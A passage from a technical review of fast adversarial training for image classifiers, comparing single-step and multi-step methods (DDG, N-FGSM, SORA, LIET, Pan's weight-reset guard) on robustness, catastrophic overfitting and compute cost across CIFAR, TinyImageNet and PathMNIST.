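| Max-margin, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

At 8/255, max-margin training is at most 0.7 points more robust than fixed-radius training, but its limit, d_max, needs less careful tuning. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while doubling the fixed radius lowered it by 16. In a related experiment with perturbations measured by Euclidean length, 37.8% of training images still had almost no margin after fixed-radius training, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

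The strong test was necessary because direct PGD attacks miss some adversarial examples on these models. An early version without the extra clean loss had 53.70% robust accuracy at 8/255 under direct PGD attacks, but 46.31% once Ding and colleagues added transferred attacks. The final version with d_max = 32/255 still had a gap of 3 points between the two tests.

### DDG sets the radius by confidence

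Max-margin training needs a long search to find each radius. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, instead set the radius from the model's confidence in the correct class, and attack with a single step. They first sorted each CIFAR-10 batch into 32 groups by confidence and changed the radius for one group at a time. Lowering it from 8/255 to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. When they used four groups, a radius of 16/255 caused catastrophic overfitting if applied to low-confidence images, but not if applied to high-confidence ones.

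Their method, DDG (Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance), sets the radius from an image's rank r in a batch of B images:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{8}{255} + \frac{2}{255}\Big[\tanh(r_i - 8) - \tanh\big((B-8) - r_i\big)\Big]$$

The radius ranges from 4/255 to 12/255. Zhao and colleagues write that confident images get the larger values. This requires ranking the images from least to most confident, but they describe the opposite order. The tanh function also levels off within about two ranks. In a batch of 128, only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a radius clearly different from 8/255, and the other seven eighths train at almost exactly that value.

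BulletTrain, by contrast, uses fewer steps for images that the model classifies confidently. The two choices are compatible, because if no perturbation within 8/255 makes the model misclassify an image, a longer search within that radius won't find one, but a larger radius may still produce an example that the model can learn from.

DDG also changes the training labels of attacked images that the model gets wrong, and penalises changes in the output between the start and end of the attack. Zhao and colleagues compared it with MART and with LAS-AWP, a version of LAS-AT. All three trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

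| Method | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 1 | 82.67% | 60.44% | 49.86% | 48.08% |
| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 54.83% | 49.68% | 47.74% |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92% | 56.37% | 51.53% | 49.46% |

The DDG paper claims that DDG beats both multi-step methods, MART and LAS-AWP, with about a tenth of their compute. The accuracy claim is based on PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, DDG's lead over MART shrinks from 5.6 points to 0.3, and it falls 1.4 points behind LAS-AWP. DDG also scores between the two under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The figure of a tenth seems to count only attack steps. Under the K+1 rule, which also counts the weight update, DDG uses 18% of their compute, before adding its extra penalty. Matching MART under AutoAttack with that much compute is still a good result.

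Little of it comes from varying the radius, though. Without the varying radius, DDG had 59.54% accuracy under PGD-10 and 49.58% under C&W, so varying it added 0.9 and 0.3 points. It also added a point of clean accuracy. The changed labels raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.2 points but lowered it under C&W by 1.0, which may explain part of the large gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

Varying the radius can also correct for unbalanced data, which extra steps are not designed to do. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use larger perturbations for rare classes than for common ones, to move the decision boundary away from the rare classes. They also vary the perturbation size over training to keep the adversarial examples from changing too abruptly.

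### Combining a larger radius with fewer steps

Friendly adversarial training combines the two kinds of adaptation. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reports runs at two training radii, both with at most ten steps of about 1.8 brightness levels each. The tests all use a radius of about 8/255.

| Loss | Training radius | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
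| Standard | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| MART | 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

The larger radius is a reasonable trade-off with the standard loss, but with TRADES it lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and barely improves accuracy under the C&W attack.

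Early stopping seems to make the larger radius much less harmful. When Ding and colleagues doubled the radius with full attacks, clean accuracy fell by 16 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 did not improve. The two results come from different networks and tests, but the contrast is large. Early stopping probably helps because four steps of 1.8 levels stay within 8 levels anyway, so doubling the radius affects only attacks that last five steps or more. Images that fool the model early keep their small perturbations, and the others get larger ones, much as in max-margin training and DDG. The larger radius might also save steps, because fewer images should withstand all ten, but the paper reports step counts only at 8/255.

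The number of steps could also grow with the radius. One-step methods do almost as well as longer attacks at 4/255, so a long attack is probably unnecessary while the radius is small. If Epsilon-Scheduling raised the number of steps from one to seven as the radius grew, training would take about 60% of the passes of the fixed version, compared with 79% when only the radius grows. The effect on robustness is untested, and the final epochs at the full radius would still need the longer attack.

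## Do stabilised single-step methods make extra steps unnecessary?

DDG used a single attack step and matched ten-step MART under AutoAttack. Other one-step methods come even closer to multi-step training, which weakens the case for two or three steps. By the K+1 rule, a second attack step raises passes per batch from 2 to 3. The extra pass is justified only if it adds robustness or prevents a collapse that no method requiring less computation would prevent.

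On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet at 8/255, the best single-step methods reach about 99% of the robust accuracy of multi-step training in less than half the time. But their stabilising measures seem to take about as much time as a second attack step, and the comparisons do not include a well-tuned PGD-2 trained under the same conditions. On PathMNIST, a tissue-image dataset, PGD-2 is still clearly better than the single-step methods.

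### Three ways to stabilise one step

In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues stabilise FGSM by adding more random noise than the attacker could. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big)$$

where each entry of the noise η lies between −2ε and 2ε. The method does not clip the result to the ε-ball, so at a radius of 8 levels a pixel can end up 24 levels from its original value. Clipping would waste much of the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 12 levels and the gradient is positive. The attack step takes the pixel to 20, and clipping would bring it back to 8. But clipping the noise alone also gives 8, so the step would have contributed nothing.

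N-FGSM takes 2 passes per batch, the same as FGSM, but its noise has to grow with the step. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. A larger step without noise did not prevent the collapse.

FGSM-PGI instead changes the attack's starting point. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), it stores each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from there. Training takes only one attack step per epoch, but the perturbation can improve over several epochs, somewhat like in a multi-step attack. FGSM-PGI also penalises differences between the model's outputs at the start and end of the attack. Its main drawback is memory use. A single copy of the perturbations for TinyImageNet takes 4.9 GB at 32 bits per value, and training used 18.57 GB in the FastAT Benchmark, compared with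 4.56 GB for N-FGSM.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, sets the step size from the curvature of the loss. Their formula for the best single step needs second derivatives, but the change in the gradient over a step of size α provides the same information:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

Here g is the gradient before the step, p contains the signs of its entries, and g′ is the gradient after the step. In the toy image with two pixels, g is (3, 1) at the clean image, and g′ is (1.8, −0.2) after a step of 2 levels. The fraction is 1.6/4 = 0.4, so the loss along the direction p peaks at α* = 2/0.6, or about 3.3 levels.

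SORA gets g′ with little extra computation, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue to the input. The attack on that batch is over by then, so SORA uses a running average of the fraction to set the step for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, limits α* to 2ε, and gives each pixel a random step between zero and α*. Like N-FGSM, it takes 2 passes and does not clip to the ball.

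On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its limit after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate hardly affected training. It was essential on PathMNIST, where robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% with the full method to 17.23% without the adaptive step size.

### Results under common conditions

To compare such methods fairly, Pan and Yao reimplemented about twenty in one program for the FastAT Benchmark. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, with the same learning-rate schedule and batch size. The program keeps the weights that do best against PGD-10 on held-out images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and training time, averaged over three seeds. NuAT penalises differences between a batch's outputs on clean and attacked images, FGSM-RS-CS discourages sudden changes in the training loss, and LIET removes label information during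 training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Seconds | TinyImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 2,066 | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 1,878 | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 2,657 | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
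| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 3,092 | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| PGD, no weight averaging | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 6,724 | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 |

LIET reaches 99% of the robust accuracy of averaged PGD training on both CIFAR datasets and 101% on TinyImageNet, in 33 to 40% of the time. Its lead on TinyImageNet is smaller than the variation between seeds. N-FGSM reaches 92 to 95% in 28 or 29% of the time. NuAT has the highest single-step score on CIFAR-10 but reaches only about half the robust accuracy of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so a good result on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee one on other datasets.

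LIET does less well on clean images, with 50.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100, seven points below averaged PGD training. FGSM-PGI loses only one point of clean accuracy there and keeps 98% of the robust accuracy, which is arguably the better result.

### Weight averaging and extra steps

Pan and Yao write that they used weight averaging with every method, but they list PGD training both with and without it. The averaged version is the right comparison for the single-step methods, which also benefited from averaging.

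Averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on TinyImageNet, and lengthened training by at most 4%. Replacing N-FGSM with averaged PGD training added only 2.7, 2.0 and 1.0 points on the same datasets, and took about 3.5 times as long. For anyone training with a short attack and no averaging, averaging is therefore a better first change than more steps.

Averaging the weights also conceals some of the instability. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, but when Pan (2026) repeated this training with three seeds in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, every run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The averaged weights change more slowly and stay robust for longer, so the program can still select a usable model. A steady benchmark score means that each run produced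 a good checkpoint at some point, and the rest of the run may have been wasted.

### Stabilising a step takes about as long as adding one

The benchmark does not include PGD-2, PGD-3, a schedule of step counts or an attack that stops early. The closest method it includes is Shafahi's "free" training.

The lack of PGD-2 in the benchmark matters because the leading single-step methods may take about as long or longer. If the benchmark's PGD attack has the usual seven to ten steps, each step after the first adds roughly 570 to 850 seconds on CIFAR-10, so PGD-2 would take about 2,500 to 2,800 seconds. LIET and FGSM-PGI fall within that range, and NuAT takes longer. These methods make only one attack step, but their penalties and extra outputs take up the time a second step would need.

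N-FGSM and SORA take less compute than PGD-2. Results from two papers can be compared fairly closely at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because both used 18-layer residual networks, trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate and tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. N-FGSM reached 48.12% robust accuracy, compared with 48.43% for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2. The second step therefore gave no measurable gain in robustness, though clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher with PGD-2.

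### Resetting the weights after a collapse

Pan instead lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its value. Because the training loss is nearly flat in this direction, gradient descent does little to move the weights back. This fits the explanations based on curvature and on epsilon overfitting, because either could keep the one-step attack from detecting the loss of robustness. Pan's work also adds a remedy that does not change the attack.

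The remedy, called a guard, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, which the benchmark does anyway.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the weights with their running average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in total.

The guard works only while the averaged weights are still robust. With plain FGSM, they eventually drift too, so the guard fails, and the result was 38.34%. Pan therefore combines the guard with a one-step method that uses two penalties on differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, one of them taken from NuAT.

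On CIFAR-10, the guarded method reached 50.45 ± 0.20% under AutoAttack over four seeds, with no collapse. Without the guard, two of the four runs ended at about 7.5% and the other two averaged 50.67%. The guarded method also scored higher than averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100 (27.15% vs. 26.90%) and TinyImageNet (20.47% vs. 19.77%).

The evidence for the guard itself is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The guard reset the weights in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Another seed collapsed without the guard but finished at 50.40% with it, even though the guard never reset the weights. Something else must have differed between those two runs, and Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which seeds collapse. In that seed's unguarded run, held-out accuracy apparently stayed high to the end while test accuracy collapsed, which the guard could not have detected.

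If half of all runs collapse, four runs will still all survive one time in 16. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Seven more runs with lower thresholds also ended between 49.90% and 50.72%, which adds some evidence of stability, although they appear to reuse the same seeds.

The threshold also has to fall within a narrow range. Healthy runs dropped by up to 6.5 points, while collapsing runs dropped by at least 9.6 in their first bad epoch. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

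The guard never activated in the main runs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the gains there come from the base method with retuned penalties. With the CIFAR-10 setting, accuracy on these datasets was 11.20% and 7.80%, respectively. Pan reports AutoAttack accuracy for the tuning runs. If Pan also used those figures to choose the setting, the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100 is slightly overstated.

The method also needs about as much compute as training with a short multi-step attack. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit, the attack takes 2, the forward passes on the clean and attacked images take 1 each, and the backward pass through both takes 4. That makes 8 units per batch, compared with 7 for PGD-2 and 9 for PGD-3. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as multi-step training.

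### Where a second step still helps

Teymourian and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of stabilised single-step methods with PGD-2. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 (3/255 for TissueMNIST), with the lead over PGD-2 in brackets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | N-FGSM | SORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 43.95% (+1.7) | 43.83% (+1.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 45.26% (+2.6) | 44.96% (+2.3) |
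| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 21.75% (+1.0) | 21.56% (+0.8) |
| TinyImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 15.77% (+1.0) | 15.38% (+0.6) |
| TissueMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 48.15% (+1.4) | 47.06% (+0.3) |
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 1.90% (−38.9) | 35.54% (−5.3) |
| PathMNIST | WideResNet-28 | 8.77% (−29.9) | 31.73% (−7.0) |

The small leads over PGD-2 are not convincing, because this PGD-2 uses a random start with half-radius steps, a combination that lowered Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results by about three points. The deficits on PathMNIST would probably grow if PGD-2 had a better step size.

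Tuning single-step methods does not close their gap with PGD-2. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Across 27 combinations of SORA's settings on PathMNIST, accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%, so even the best was below PGD-2's 47.50%. A poor setting can remove nearly all of a single-step method's robustness, while PGD-2 loses only a few points with a poor step size. Searching for a good setting also quickly uses up the computation saved, since two single-step runs take 4 passes per batch and one PGD-2 run takes 3.

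With vision transformers, the benefit of a second attack step also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer had 21.91% robust accuracy when trained with plain FGSM and 22.21% when trained with PGD-2, so the second step added only 0.30 percentage points. On PathMNIST, SORA reached 25.74% and PGD-2 reached 43.09%.

De Jorge and colleagues found that PGD-2 collapsed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at larger radii where N-FGSM did not, so noise can prevent collapse better than a second step. But N-FGSM also fell further behind PGD-10 as the radius grew. Attacks of intermediate length may be the best choice at large radii, since PGD-5 and FW-AT-Adapt kept nearly all of PGD-10's robustness at 16/255.

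Long training is a weaker argument for extra steps now that N-FGSM has completed a long schedule without collapsing. Longer training makes FGSM with a random start more likely to collapse, and that method's scores varied by more than five points between seeds over the benchmark's 100 epochs. N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best epoch to 36.56% at the last, but this was the gradual overfitting that also affects PGD-10, and keeping the weights from the best epoch largely solves it.

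Extra steps seem to matter least on ImageNet at small radii. At 2/255, plain FGSM had 38.21% robust accuracy and N-FGSM 38.07%. At 6/255, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%, while FGSM with a random start reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite at that radius, which adds to the suspicion that chance determines whether plain FGSM or the random-start version fails. Neither set of runs included a multi-step method for comparison.

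### The missing comparisons

The most useful addition to the FastAT Benchmark would be PGD-2 with weight averaging, a clean start and half-radius steps. It would show whether LIET and FGSM-PGI do better than simply adding a second attack step, which takes about the same time. Adding PGD-5 and a schedule such as Amata would show how far a few more steps can close the remaining gap to full PGD training.

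FGSM-PGI, LIET and the guarded method also need tests on PathMNIST and at 16/255, where single-step training has the most trouble. Pan tested the guarded method only at 8/255 on the benchmark's three datasets. Neither the benchmark nor Pan's comparison includes SORA.

Stabilisers and extra steps might also work well together. GradAlign stopped PGD-2 from collapsing at large radii, but it needed a lot of compute. Adding N-FGSM's noise to a two-step attack or resetting a collapsing PGD-2 run to its averaged weights would take no extra passes. By the estimate above, a PGD-2 run on CIFAR-10 would take less than 50 minutes on the benchmark's hardware.
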